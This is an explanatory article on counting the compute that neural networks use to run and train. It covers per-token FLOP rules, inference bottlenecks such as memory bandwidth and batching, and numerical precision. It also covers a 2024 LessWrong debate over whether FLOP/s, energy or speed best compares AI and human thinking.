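# Does the compute used to run a neural network measure its capability, and can software shrink it?

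## How the computing done by a neural network is counted

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of learned numbers, called parameters. Running one consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding, so researchers measure the work by counting arithmetic operations. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Researchers use the count to compare AI systems and to estimate what each costs to run. Some people also use it to compare AI systems with the human brain, which is more contentious.

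Language models, the networks behind chatbots, handle text as tokens. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. It averages about three quarters of an English word, but the ratio varies with the text and the method of splitting it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens in one collection of web pages, or 0.71 words per token. Given some text, the network produces a probability for every token that might come next. Each run from input to output is called a forward pass. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 1,000 tokens ordinarily takes 1,000 forward passes.

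Training sets the network's parameters. The developer runs the network over a huge body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. Inference is the use of the finished model, with the parameters fixed. A developer trains each model once, so a single total in FLOP describes the training compute. Inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, so its compute should be stated per token, per answer or per second.

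### Two FLOP to run, six to train

Nearly all the parameters sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers representing the current token by a matrix to get a new list. For example, a matrix that turns three numbers into two has six parameters. To get each output, the chip multiplies each of the three inputs by its own parameter and adds the product to a running total, which makes six multiplications and six additions for the two outputs. In a matrix of any size, each parameter accounts for one multiplication and one addition, so a network with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* FLOP per token.

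Kaplan and colleagues stated this rule for the transformer, the design that most language models use. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token, *N* is the number of these active parameters.

Training adds a backward pass, which computes how much each parameter contributed to the error. It requires two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass. One computes the correction to the parameters, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. This adds 4 FLOP per parameter to the forward pass's 2, so training takes about 6*N* FLOP per token, or 6*ND* over *D* tokens of training text.

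Meta's largest Llama 3 model gives a check. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta's team, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), put its training text at 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those numbers is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, exactly the team's own figure for training compute. (This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the team may well have used the same formula.)

The two rules also imply that running a model has taken more arithmetic than training it once users have put more than three times as many tokens through it as it trained on. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that threshold is 45 trillion. Ege Erdil (2025) noted in *Inference economics of language models*, a theoretical study from the research organisation Epoch AI, that the cumulative cost of running language models had become comparable to the cost of training them, and in some cases larger.

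### A worked example

The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters, all of them active for every token. One token therefore takes 2 × 8 billion = 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1.6 × 10¹³.

The compute used per second depends on how fast the model generates tokens. Erdil cites about 400 tokens per second as the fastest service for this model on Nvidia chips in 2024. At that rate the answer takes 2.5 seconds, and the model uses 6.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s for one user. At 50 tokens per second, the same answer would take 20 seconds at 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, but the total compute would be the same.

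Leading models were much larger than this one even then. In an earlier essay, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), Erdil estimated that one forward pass of a state-of-the-art model takes between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP, which corresponds to 50 to 500 billion active parameters under the 2-FLOP rule.

The rule does not count attention, the step in which the network compares the current token with every earlier one. These comparisons multiply computed numbers by each other, not by parameters, so counting parameters leaves them out. The work they add grows with the length of the text. Erdil gives the extra work per token as 4 FLOP × the number of layers × the width of the attention step × the number of tokens so far. The 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so attention adds about 524,000 FLOP for each earlier token. After 1,000 tokens, this adds 3%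 to the basic count. After about 30,000 tokens, attention takes as much computing as everything else combined, and at 128,000, the longest text the model accepts, it takes about four times as much.

Processing the prompt also takes compute. Every token of the question, and of any document supplied with it, has to pass through the network before the answer can begin, at roughly the same 2*N* FLOP each. If a user supplies a 10,000-token document and wants a 1,000-token answer, the model processes 11,000 tokens. With attention included, this takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, thirteen times the figure for the answer alone. Multiplying only the length of the answer by 2*N* can therefore underestimate the total by a factor of ten, even if the assumptions about the model are correct.

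Researchers also differ on smaller details of the count. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which form the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, while other researchers include them. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares three conventions: without embeddings, with them, and with attention added. Depending on the convention, the fitted exponent, which describes how quickly a model's error falls as training compute grows, ranged from 0.065 to 0.074. The choice matters mostly for small experimental models. According to the correction terms in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), the compute left out by ignoring embeddings and attention shrinks relative to 2*N* as the network grows, provided the text length and vocabulary size stay fixed.

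### Four quantities that people confuse

"The compute of a model" can mean four different things, which in the example differ by up to a factor of 60,000. The peak figure in the table is for Nvidia's H100, the chip Meta used to train the largest Llama 3 model.

| Quantity | Unit | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak rate of the chip | FLOP/s | 10¹⁵, for 16-bit numbers |
| Rate actually used | FLOP/s | 6.4 × 10¹², for one user at 400 tokens per second |
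| Work per token | FLOP | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Work per task | FLOP | 1.6 × 10¹³, for a 1,000-token answer |

A chip's peak FLOP/s is fixed by its hardware, but the rate it achieves depends on what it is running and how well engineers have arranged the work. Even in training, where engineers have the most freedom to arrange the work, Meta's team got 380 to 430 trillion FLOP/s out of each H100, or 38 to 43% of the peak. Adding up the peak ratings of all the chips in a data centre therefore gives the most they could do, which may be several times what they actually do.

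Work per token depends on the model and, through attention, on the length of the text, but not on the speed of the chip. Work per task also depends on how many tokens the model processes to reach an answer. If a model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning before its 1,000-token reply, the work per token barely changes, but the work per task rises at least tenfold. Two models with identical FLOP per token can therefore use very different amounts of compute on the same question.

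### Why a chip stands idle while it writes

Dividing an H100's peak rate by the work per token gives 62,500 tokens per second for the 8-billion-parameter model. No single user gets close to that speed, mostly because of the time it takes to move numbers around.

The parameters are stored in memory next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Those circuits can hold only a small part of the model at once, so each forward pass has to read all the parameters from memory again. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the model takes up 16 gigabytes. An H100 can move 3.3 terabytes per second (its memory bandwidth), so one full read takes about 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes 16 microseconds at the peak rate. With a single user, the arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. The chip cannot use that time to start on the next token, because computing it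 requires the current token as input.

Serving many users together changes this. Once a parameter has reached the arithmetic circuits, the chip can apply it to the current token of every user in the batch before fetching the next one. For the simplest case, one chip and short texts, Erdil writes the time for each forward pass as

$$\text{time} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

where *p* is the number of bytes per parameter, *B* the memory bandwidth, *b* the number of users in the batch and *C* the chip's FLOP/s. The left-hand term is the time to read the parameters, and the right-hand term is the time to do the arithmetic. The formula takes the larger of the two because a chip can do both at once.

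The terms are equal when *b* = *pC*/2*B*, which for an H100 with 16-bit numbers is about 300 users, whatever the size of the model. In this idealised picture, each user still gets about 200 tokens per second as the batch grows to 300, and the cost per token falls in inverse proportion to the batch size. Beyond 300, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, so everybody's answers slow down and the cost per token stops falling.

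Real servers save less than the formula suggests. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Zhuang et al., 2026) reports that going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6, where the formula would suggest 6. The savings are probably steepest below 8 requests, a range the paper did not measure.

The tokens of a prompt can be processed as a batch even when there is only one user, because they are all available from the start and one read of the parameters can serve many of them. Erdil estimates that chips running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reach about 17% of their peak speed while generating output and probably 50% or more while reading a prompt. At those rates, a token of input should cost about a third as much as a token of output, which was roughly the ratio in OpenAI's 2024 prices for its GPT-4o model.

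Delays in communication between chips can limit speed more than memory bandwidth does. The 400 tokens per second in the example is twice what one H100 could manage if it read all the parameters for every token. A company can exceed that limit by splitting the model across several chips, each of which reads only its own share. The chips then have to exchange results about four times per layer, and each exchange takes at least about 7 microseconds, however little data it carries. Over 32 layers this adds up to 0.9 of the 2.5 milliseconds available per token at 400 tokens per second. In Erdil's full model, such delays matter more than bandwidth for fast service at scale, and doubling the bandwidth shortens the time per token by 20% at most when texts are short. He points to Groq's chips, which have about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 but served the same models only two to three times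 faster.

Bandwidth matters again with long texts. To avoid repeating work, the software keeps intermediate results for every earlier token and reads them back at each step. For the 8-billion-parameter model, these results take up about 131 kilobytes per token, so generating each new token for a user with 100,000 tokens of text requires reading an extra 13 gigabytes, nearly as much as the parameters themselves. Each user's results are separate, so a larger batch does not reduce the amount read per user. Erdil concludes that models with the usual forms of attention reach the bandwidth limit on long texts whatever the batch size.

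Arithmetic is often not the bottleneck, so engineers sometimes increase the FLOP per token to reduce time or cost. The model DeepSeek-V3 uses a form of attention that needs about four times the usual arithmetic but stores much less data. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them all in a single forward pass. The two models together do more arithmetic than the large one would alone, but Erdil finds that they can generate text up to twice as fast at the same cost.

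### Numerical precision

The amount of work in a FLOP also depends on how many bits are used to store each number. Computers can use 64 bits, or 16, 8 or 4. Shorter numbers have fewer possible values, but operations on them need less circuitry and less memory traffic. The H100 has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit ones. In a reply to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the commenter Max H pointed out that the number a manufacturer can print in a datasheet depends heavily on whether the operations are 64-bit multiplications or 8-bit additions. Some chips reach their highest rates on whole numbers. Those operations are not floating-point, though people often still call them FLOP.

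Storing the parameters of the 8-billion-parameter model in 8 bits leaves its count at 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, but the model then takes up 8 gigabytes and one H100 can read it in half the time. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, Erdil calculates a cost per million tokens of $0.70 with 16-bit parameters, $0.37 with 8-bit and $0.23 with 4-bit, although the FLOP count is the same in all three cases. Rounding the parameters can also make a model's answers worse, which those prices do not reflect. A rate in FLOP/s should therefore be stated with its precision, and rates at different precisions need to be corrected before they are compared.

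### The exchange of January 2024

Max H's remark about datasheets came in January 2024, during a longer argument with Erdil on the discussion forum LessWrong over whether FLOP/s is a sensible measure of thinking. They disagreed about whether the number is still meaningful for a network, such as the brain, whose hardware can run nothing else. Erdil's defence of the measure relied on the empirical claim that the capabilities of neural networks closely follow the compute used to train and run them. That left open why the inference compute a network needs today should matter if better software will one day deliver the same ability with a tenth as much.

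## The case that FLOP and FLOP/s are the best measure of thinking

Erdil wrote *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* to rebut a common comparison between chips and neurons. The clock in a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most neural networks, ticks about a billion times a second (1 GHz), while neurons typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second. From this ratio of between 10 million and a billion, some people conclude that AI thinks many orders of magnitude faster than humans do. A commenter on the post traced the argument to a 2010 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. As the commenter recalled it, Yudkowsky held that processors were already fast enough and lacked only the brain's algorithm.

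Erdil proposed to compare quantities of arithmetic instead: training compute in FLOP, and inference compute in FLOP per token or per second.

### Why the clock does not set the speed

Every useful step in running a neural network takes more than one tick of the chip's clock. Erdil's example is Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Reading from its fastest shared on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next fastest takes 200 to 350. With these and other delays, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or 6,300 ticks. A multiplication large enough to use the arithmetic circuits well takes about 100 microseconds, or 140,000 ticks.

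A language model has to do many of these multiplications in a row. Erdil assumed 100 layers with two successive multiplications each, so one forward pass takes 200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds, and the model can write 50 tokens a second. This assumes that the chip does the attention step in parallel with the rest of the layer; otherwise the sequence is about twice as long. The chip's clock ticks 28 million times for each token. Batching many users together raises total output, which depends mostly on the chip's FLOP/s, but it doesn't speed up any single text.

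The arithmetic is correct, but 20 milliseconds is not a hard limit, because it assumes multiplications big enough to keep the chip busy, which a company wants if it is trying to keep costs down. At 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow more than 1,000 tokens a second. For the 32-layer Llama 3 model, Erdil's method gives about 156 tokens a second, whereas the fastest service on Nvidia chips in 2024 reached about 400. Fifty tokens a second is about 37 words a second, much faster than the four or so that most adults read, though Erdil described it as not far from human reading speed.

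The clock comparison still overstates the chip's speed advantage. If one multiplication in the sequence corresponds to one round of neurons firing, an assumption that favors the chip, the A100 completes 10,000 rounds a second at 100 microseconds each, or about 220,000 at 4.5 microseconds. That makes it about 100 to 2,000 times faster than neurons firing 100 times a second, rather than 10 million times faster.

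An engineer who works on AI chips replied that special hardware could recover much of the lost factor. If every parameter had its own multiplying circuit, as every connection in the brain has its own synapse, the engineer estimated that a network could run one to two million times faster than a brain. Built this way, a model with 175 billion parameters would need about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100. Another participant objected that a chip with 10¹⁵ such circuits would cover about two square kilometres, and that the speed of light would limit a single clock on it to roughly 300,000 ticks a second. The engineer proposed spreading the circuits over some 10,000 chips with optical links between them, but thought nobody would build such a machine for now, because slower, shared hardware produces far more economic value from the same silicon. The clock ratio may therefore be relevant to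 what physics allows, but it is a poor guide to AI on the chips that companies use.

### A brain's worth of arithmetic

Erdil's argument for measuring thinking in FLOP starts from an estimate, which he cites without deriving, that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. An H100 has the same peak rate on 16-bit numbers, but it uses 700 watts and the brain uses 20. Erdil estimates that one forward pass of a leading model takes 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP. Dividing the brain's rate by this gives 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, which is 20 to 200 times the speed he calculated from latency. He concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than humans, though they were much better at work that could be split across many chips.

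The division is right, but it compares a peak rate for the brain with a practical speed for the chip. The same division also gives an H100 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, though memory reads keep it far below that when it writes for a single user. A brain running a language model might face delays of its own. Measured by peak rate, the brain and the H100 tie. That refutes a ten-million-fold advantage for the chip, but it doesn't show that the brain could produce tokens faster.

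### All the people and all the chips

Erdil then extended the estimate to all eight billion people alive, who at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each come to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. He argued that if the world's AIs were doing orders of magnitude more arithmetic than that, there would be a good case that they were thinking faster than humanity in some important sense.

Epoch AI measures the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI's estimates of quarterly sales for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. In Erdil's figures one H100 matches one brain, so when Erdil wrote, the world's AI chips could do about as much arithmetic as 1.6 million people, or one five-thousandth of humanity.

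The same sales estimates add up to more than 6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which implies more than 18 million at the end of that year. At 16-bit precision, 18 million H100-equivalents can do 1.8 × 10²² FLOP/s, about 1/440 of 8 × 10²⁴. At 8-bit precision, they can do 3.6 × 10²², about 1/220.

AIs actually do less arithmetic than this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips once they are delivered, but some take longer to come online in a data centre. It also uses peak rates, which are higher than the rates chips achieve in practice. And companies use many of their chips to develop models rather than run finished ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly as much as the whole world had two years earlier. OpenAI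 used about half its compute that year for research and training, and about half to serve users.

The gap is closing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If the total stock grew 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, its peak rate would pass 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s in 2031 or 2032, depending on the precision. If chips achieved only 40% of their peak, this would happen a year later. Erdil asked for a lead of orders of magnitude, and a hundredfold lead would take another five years. This is a long extrapolation, and Epoch AI sees some evidence, though not statistically significant, that growth has slowed further.

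FLOP/s may also be an incomplete measure of how much AI the world can run. *AI chips*, a page of Epoch AI's findings, reports that global capacity for running AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The agent figure comes from an index that includes memory and communication between chips.

### Fast tokens and good tokens

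Max H thought Erdil's own calculation showed that language models were already thinking much faster than people, at least in some sense. Fifty tokens a second is about five lines of code a second, or 18,000 lines an hour, which Max H put at easily a hundred times the output of an average developer working without AI. He set aside the quality of the code and admitted that models could do little beyond boilerplate and brand-new projects.

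Erdil agreed that AIs can think faster than humans, though not by seven orders of magnitude, but he denied that the models of early 2024 did so once the quality of their thinking was taken into account. A program can produce random tokens very quickly, but better tokens take longer. OpenAI's GPT-4 took longer per token than the older GPT-3.5, yet Erdil considered GPT-4 the faster thinker on any nontrivial task. Compute per token matches his ranking of the two models, while tokens per second reverses it, provided that GPT-4 was slower because it did more arithmetic, as his argument assumes.

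Erdil also argued that if GPT-4 thinks faster than a person because it writes faster, then by the same logic a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. He called this an unproductive way to use the idea of thinking speed.

These examples are better evidence against tokens per second than for FLOP/s. A supercomputer simulating the weather does far more arithmetic per second than a chatbot answering one user, but it doesn't think. FLOP/s can rank thinkers only if they turn arithmetic into thought in roughly similar ways. Erdil partly accepted this. He said software differences between AI models and the brain can make comparing their FLOP/s hard to interpret, but he still expected it to be more informative than comparing token speeds.

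### Comparing speed on shared tasks

One commenter argued that what matters is how fast a system solves problems, not its FLOP/s, and that AI had done every task it could do at all far faster than humans. Erdil replied that "far faster" covered very different gaps. Computers multiply 32-bit integers faster than people by ten orders of magnitude or more, but write text faster by only about 1.3, assuming 20 words a second for the model and one for a quick typist. (At three quarters of a word per token, the writing gap is nearer 1.6.) If fast circuits gave AI a general advantage in thinking, the gap should not differ so much between tasks.

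Erdil also thought the claim was close to a tautology, because people don't say that AI can do a task until it beats the best humans in a reasonable time. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue was about as strong as the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but it needed a supercomputer. Programs on ordinary computers were weaker. Erdil argued that with vastly more time per move than a human, they would have been stronger even than Deep Blue, so they were superhuman but slow. A critic objected that humans made better use of extra time than the programs did, and that the computers of the day would have run out of memory. The first objection is beside the point, since Erdil was giving the extra time only to the machine, but the second is harder to dismiss.

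Another commenter wanted to compare speed only by timing tasks that both systems can do, because a system that can't solve a problem is neither faster nor slower at it. On that basis, the commenter put the language models of 2024 at 10 to 100 times faster than humans. A future AI that relied on long searches might be faster than people on easy problems but slower on hard ones.

Erdil answered that he would call such an AI faster at a range of tasks, but would not say that it thinks faster. In his view, narrow systems can be very fast, but systems tend to slow down as they become more general. He wanted a general notion of speed because people draw general conclusions from it, such as that fast AI will accelerate history.

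The commenter replied with the good point that AI can accelerate history only once it can do the work that advances history, such as research, and that its speed at research can then be compared directly with a human's. This comparison doesn't require a general measure of thinking speed. FLOP/s would still help to estimate how many AI researchers the world's chips could run at once, but not how soon any one of them would finish. When each step of the research depends on the one before, a thousand researchers who each need ten years cannot replace one who needs a week.

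Serial speed has limits too. In an example from the same discussion, an AI does a decade of engine design in a day, but each round of building and testing prototypes still takes two months. Although the AI thinks thousands of times faster than human engineers, it needs 20 months for ten rounds that would take them 100 years, a speedup of 60 times.

### The two replies to Max H

Max H's main objection was that FLOP/s normally measures what a user can get out of a chip, whereas for a brain it describes what happens inside. Erdil asked whether Max H would still object if future networks ran on specialised hardware that, like the brain, could execute only one architecture. Erdil thought FLOP/s would be a sensible measure in that case, because a neural network's capabilities are known to depend closely on the compute used to train and run it.

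This argument defends FLOP/s as a predictor of ability, even if no one could use a brain, or a chip built for one network, to do 10¹⁵ arbitrary sums a second. The weather simulation isn't a counterexample, because the claim covers only neural networks. But the measure now depends on an empirical regularity that researchers have observed in artificial networks. Applying it to the brain means assuming that the brain gets about as much ability out of each operation as artificial networks do.

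Max H also argued that even if simulating a brain neuron by neuron takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, some other process might produce the same results with much less. Erdil agreed, but wrote that even if future software matched GPT-4 with a tenth of the inference compute, "it still makes sense to care about what inference with GPT-4 costs ...", and that the same is true of the brain.

With that concession, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is an estimate of what the brain uses rather than the minimum its abilities require, and the same applies to the total for humanity. If AI software needed only a tenth of the brain's arithmetic for the same thinking, the world's chips could match all human thought at 8 × 10²³ FLOP/s. At the growth rate above, their peak capacity would pass that level in 2029 or 2030 instead of 2031 or 2032.

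## The case that FLOP/s describes the machine and not the thinking

Max H's objection starts with what FLOP/s means on a chip's datasheet. A chip rated at 1 million FLOP/s can take in 2 million numbers every second, add or multiply them in pairs and return 1 million results. The user chooses the numbers and can check the answers. Real software runs below the peak rate, but the rating still describes something the chip can do for its owner.

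People can't directly use their brain's computing power for arithmetic. Most need a pencil and several minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers, even though, by Erdil's figure, their brains do the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second. That figure is the amount of arithmetic a computer would need to do each second to reproduce what the neurons are doing. Max H thought this was a dubious use of FLOP/s.

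Someone making the same argument in another LessWrong thread added that a neuron can't perform an arbitrary multiplication, and that at best it can be fairly modeled as multiplying over a limited range of inputs. An opponent replied that counts for artificial networks have similar defects. A student's first network probably contains many neurons that could be deleted without changing the results, and the GPU running it spends much of its time multiplying by zero. People count all these operations anyway, because "useful" operations are hard to define and harder to measure.

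That is a good answer to the complaint about waste, but the GPU and the brain still differ. The GPU does perform the wasted multiplications, and its owner could have it perform others instead. Because the brain performs no floating-point operations, its FLOP/s figure is a conversion that depends on how much of the biology the person doing it decides to imitate.

### Enough and required

A circuit that adds two 8-bit whole numbers performs a single addition. A standard design has 28 transistors for each bit, or 224 in all. If an engineer simulated the circuit electrically, using 10 FLOP to update each transistor at each of 1,000 time steps, the simulation would need 224 × 10 × 1,000 = 2.24 million FLOP to produce one sum. Simulating the circuit's atoms would take many orders of magnitude more FLOP and give the same sum.

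*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes a simulation of the entire processor from an early Atari games console. Engineers photographed the silicon and mapped its 3,510 transistors. A simulator computed the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, accurately enough to run the original games, and generated about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. An ordinary emulator is enough to play the games. It applies the effect of each instruction to the chip's registers and memory without simulating the transistors.

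A reader's comment on *Brain performance in FLOPS*, AI Impacts' collection of other people's estimates, extends the comparison. An embedded processor from the early 2000s can perfectly emulate the Z80, another early microprocessor, but simulating three large molecules and a couple of thousand smaller ones in real time takes a very powerful computer. It would be odd to conclude that the molecules do more computing than the Z80.

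An accurate simulation therefore shows how much arithmetic is enough to produce the same outputs, but another process may produce them with far less. Partly for this reason, published estimates for the brain range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's estimates rise with the detail of the simulation, even though the brain's thinking stays the same: 10¹⁸ for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for a simulation of the neurons' electrical behaviour and 10²⁵ for one that includes their metabolism.

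Some estimates avoid this problem by starting from what the brain does. Eric Drexler compared narrow tasks that AI systems perform with similar tasks that parts of the brain perform, and concluded that a computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. This is harder for Max H to dismiss because it doesn't count the brain's biological processes as computation. Like Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimates, it is still an estimate of how much compute is enough, since a better program might do the same tasks with less.

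Max H listed three ordinary ways to reduce the compute a simulation needs: skip the parts that don't affect the output, use lower precision, and store results for reuse. All three work on the adder, and none requires a new theory of addition. A programmer can ignore the voltages, use 8-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones, or look up the answer in a table of 65,536 stored sums.

But the programmer knows what an adder is for, whereas nobody knows which of the brain's activity is dispensable. A process that needs much less compute may therefore exist, but the argument doesn't show that it does. Erdil accepted the logic and argued instead that the compute needed at present is important. He could also have pointed out that a better program might use fewer FLOP per token than GPT-4, so GPT-4's figure may also be higher than necessary. If both figures were too high by the same factor, the comparison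 between them would still hold. They probably aren't, because the brain's figure may include the compute needed to imitate cells, which has no counterpart in GPT-4's.

### Energy as the rival measure

When Erdil asked about hardware that can run only one network, Max H answered that energy and power were the safest and most rigorous way to compare the computation of AIs and humans. A watt is the same unit for a brain and a chip, so the comparison doesn't require deciding what counts as an operation. He argued that several billion living people prove that about 20 watts is enough to run a very capable mind, not counting the energy used to train it. By this measure, one H100 counts as 35 brains rather than one.

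The brain's 20 watts is also just the power that is enough for a machine made of neurons. The brain is proof that physics allows a mind to run on that much power, but not that engineers can get silicon to do the same.

Max H also inferred from power density that anyone who got the brain's computation running in silicon could run it enormously faster. A high-end processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 per cubic centimetre if it is a millimetre thick, against about 0.01 per cubic centimetre for the brain, a gap of five orders of magnitude. The inference depends on silicon needing about as little energy per step as neurons do. On Erdil's figures, the H100 needs 35 times as much energy per operation, which reduces the gap by about one and a half orders of magnitude. Higher power density also does little to shorten the wait for data from memory.

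Running the same network on different hardware is a direct test of energy as a measure. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) gave about a million questions to more than 20 language models, each with at most 20 billion active parameters, and recorded accuracy and power use on several kinds of chip. With identical models, data-centre chips delivered at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as chips made for personal computers.

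The team also found that accuracy per joule (a joule is the energy of one watt for one second) rose 18-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 5.9. The team warns that software readings of power can be off by 10 to 15%, but that error is small compared with the hardware gain. New hardware can evidently cut the energy used per answer several-fold while the network, its answers and its FLOP per token stay the same.

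If FLOP/s is a poor measure because it describes the machine and not the thinking, energy is a worse one. FLOP/s depends on the speed of the hardware, but the total FLOP for an answer doesn't, whereas even the total energy for an answer varies with the hardware.

Moving data also takes energy. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites a review by Dally and colleagues in which adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take some 64,000 times as much. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) fitted the measured energy of language models to counts of arithmetic and memory operations and found a much smaller gap, with 1.9 picojoules per FLOP and 4.3 per memory operation. The figures probably differ because the first is for a bare adding circuit, while the second spreads a working chip's energy over everything it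 does. With memory operations included, one set of coefficients predicted energy better than rival formulas fitted to each model separately. The FLOP count is therefore useful for predicting energy, but it has to be combined with a count of memory operations.

The brain has the same complication. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* puts the human cortex at about 20 watts and notes that only a fraction of this goes to computation. This doesn't affect Max H's bound, since the whole system still runs on 20 watts, but it makes energy a poor way to rank thinkers by how much they compute.

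### Equal FLOP, unequal speed and price

Engineers make the more practical objection that models with equal FLOP can differ widely in what they cost to run. Erdil's own prices for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 fall by two thirds when its parameters go from 16-bit to 4-bit, though the FLOP count stays the same.

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) collected examples, mostly image-recognition networks, whose speed did not match their FLOP count. EfficientNet models processed fewer images per second than RegNet and Swin Transformer models with similar FLOP counts. EfficientNet's designers had optimised it for a low FLOP count, so comparing networks by FLOP makes it look more efficient than it is.

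The same researchers compared two versions of one image network with similar FLOP and parameter counts, one with 48 layers and the other with wider layers. The deep version clearly performed better for the FLOP it used, but not necessarily for the time it took per image, because a chip has to run layers in order, while it can do the work inside each layer in parallel.

Removing arithmetic doesn't always save time. Engineers can split a network's large matrices into smaller factors and eliminate up to 75% of its FLOP, but the result can run more slowly on a GPU, which handles one big multiplication more efficiently than several small ones. Setting most of a network's parameters to zero can in theory reduce the arithmetic by orders of magnitude, but the gain in speed is much smaller.

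Language models behave similarly. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (Bian, Yan and Venkataraman, 2025) timed a range of open models on a single A100, running one request at a time with 128 input tokens and 256 output tokens. Models of the same size, which need about the same FLOP per token, differed in latency by up to 3.5 times. MiniCPM-1B was slower than Qwen2.5-14B, although the larger model does roughly ten times the arithmetic by the 2*N* rule. Latency rose in proportion to the number of layers, but widening the layers did not affect latency in the smaller models.

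FLOP predicts speed worst when a model serves one request at a time, because the arithmetic circuits are mostly idle. In large batches, arithmetic should account for more of the time, so such reversals should be rarer. But many people run models one request at a time, and the problem affects design decisions. *Bolmo* (2025), which presents a language model that reads bytes instead of tokens, chose the model's architecture largely by measured speed because it considered FLOP a suboptimal guide.

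Results for energy are mixed. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) tested models that analyse computer code and found no correlation between FLOP and energy when the models looked for duplicated code, but a positive one when they looked for security flaws. On simple tasks, a model can do far less computation than the theoretical count. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from counting operations the model never performed, rather than from a flaw in the unit.

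Erdil's side can reasonably reply that FLOP tracks time and energy much better within one design. Dehghani and colleagues found that most measures of efficiency are correlated among variants of a single model family. When they changed only the size of the patches into which an image network divides its input, FLOP per image fell 84-fold across the range and time per image fell 65-fold, while the number of parameters rose slightly. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) reports that latency rose with FLOP for each of two language models used to reorder search results. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) describes earlier work on image classifiers in which energy use correlated significantly with FLOP within one architecture but little across architectures.

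The errors across architectures are also small compared with the one Erdil set out to correct. A factor of 3.5, or even ten, matters a lot to a company choosing a model, but it hardly affects an argument about whether chips think ten million times faster than neurons.

### Counting each kind of chip separately

The engineers' complaint becomes more serious as chip designs diverge. In 2026, a chip engineer and an AI policy researcher proposed that forecasters stop using one measure for all AI hardware and model each type of architecture separately. They argued that the usual measures suit GPUs and similar chips such as Google's TPUs, but not chips that arrange memory differently or have a particular network design wired into the silicon. For instance, forecasters often track the speed of the separate memory modules beside a GPU. A Groq chip has no such modules, so it scores zero on that measure,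 even though its on-chip memory lets it move data at 150 terabytes a second, far faster than an H100 does.

Under the proposal, each architecture would have its own profile of bottlenecks, covering chip design, the processes for designing and manufacturing chips, and deployment. Forecasters would estimate how each architecture will grow as engineers remove those bottlenecks. These estimates would help predict how much useful work the world's chips can do, which also matters for laws that set thresholds in FLOP. The proposal is only an outline so far, and it would give up the convenience of a single total such as Epoch AI's H100-equivalents.

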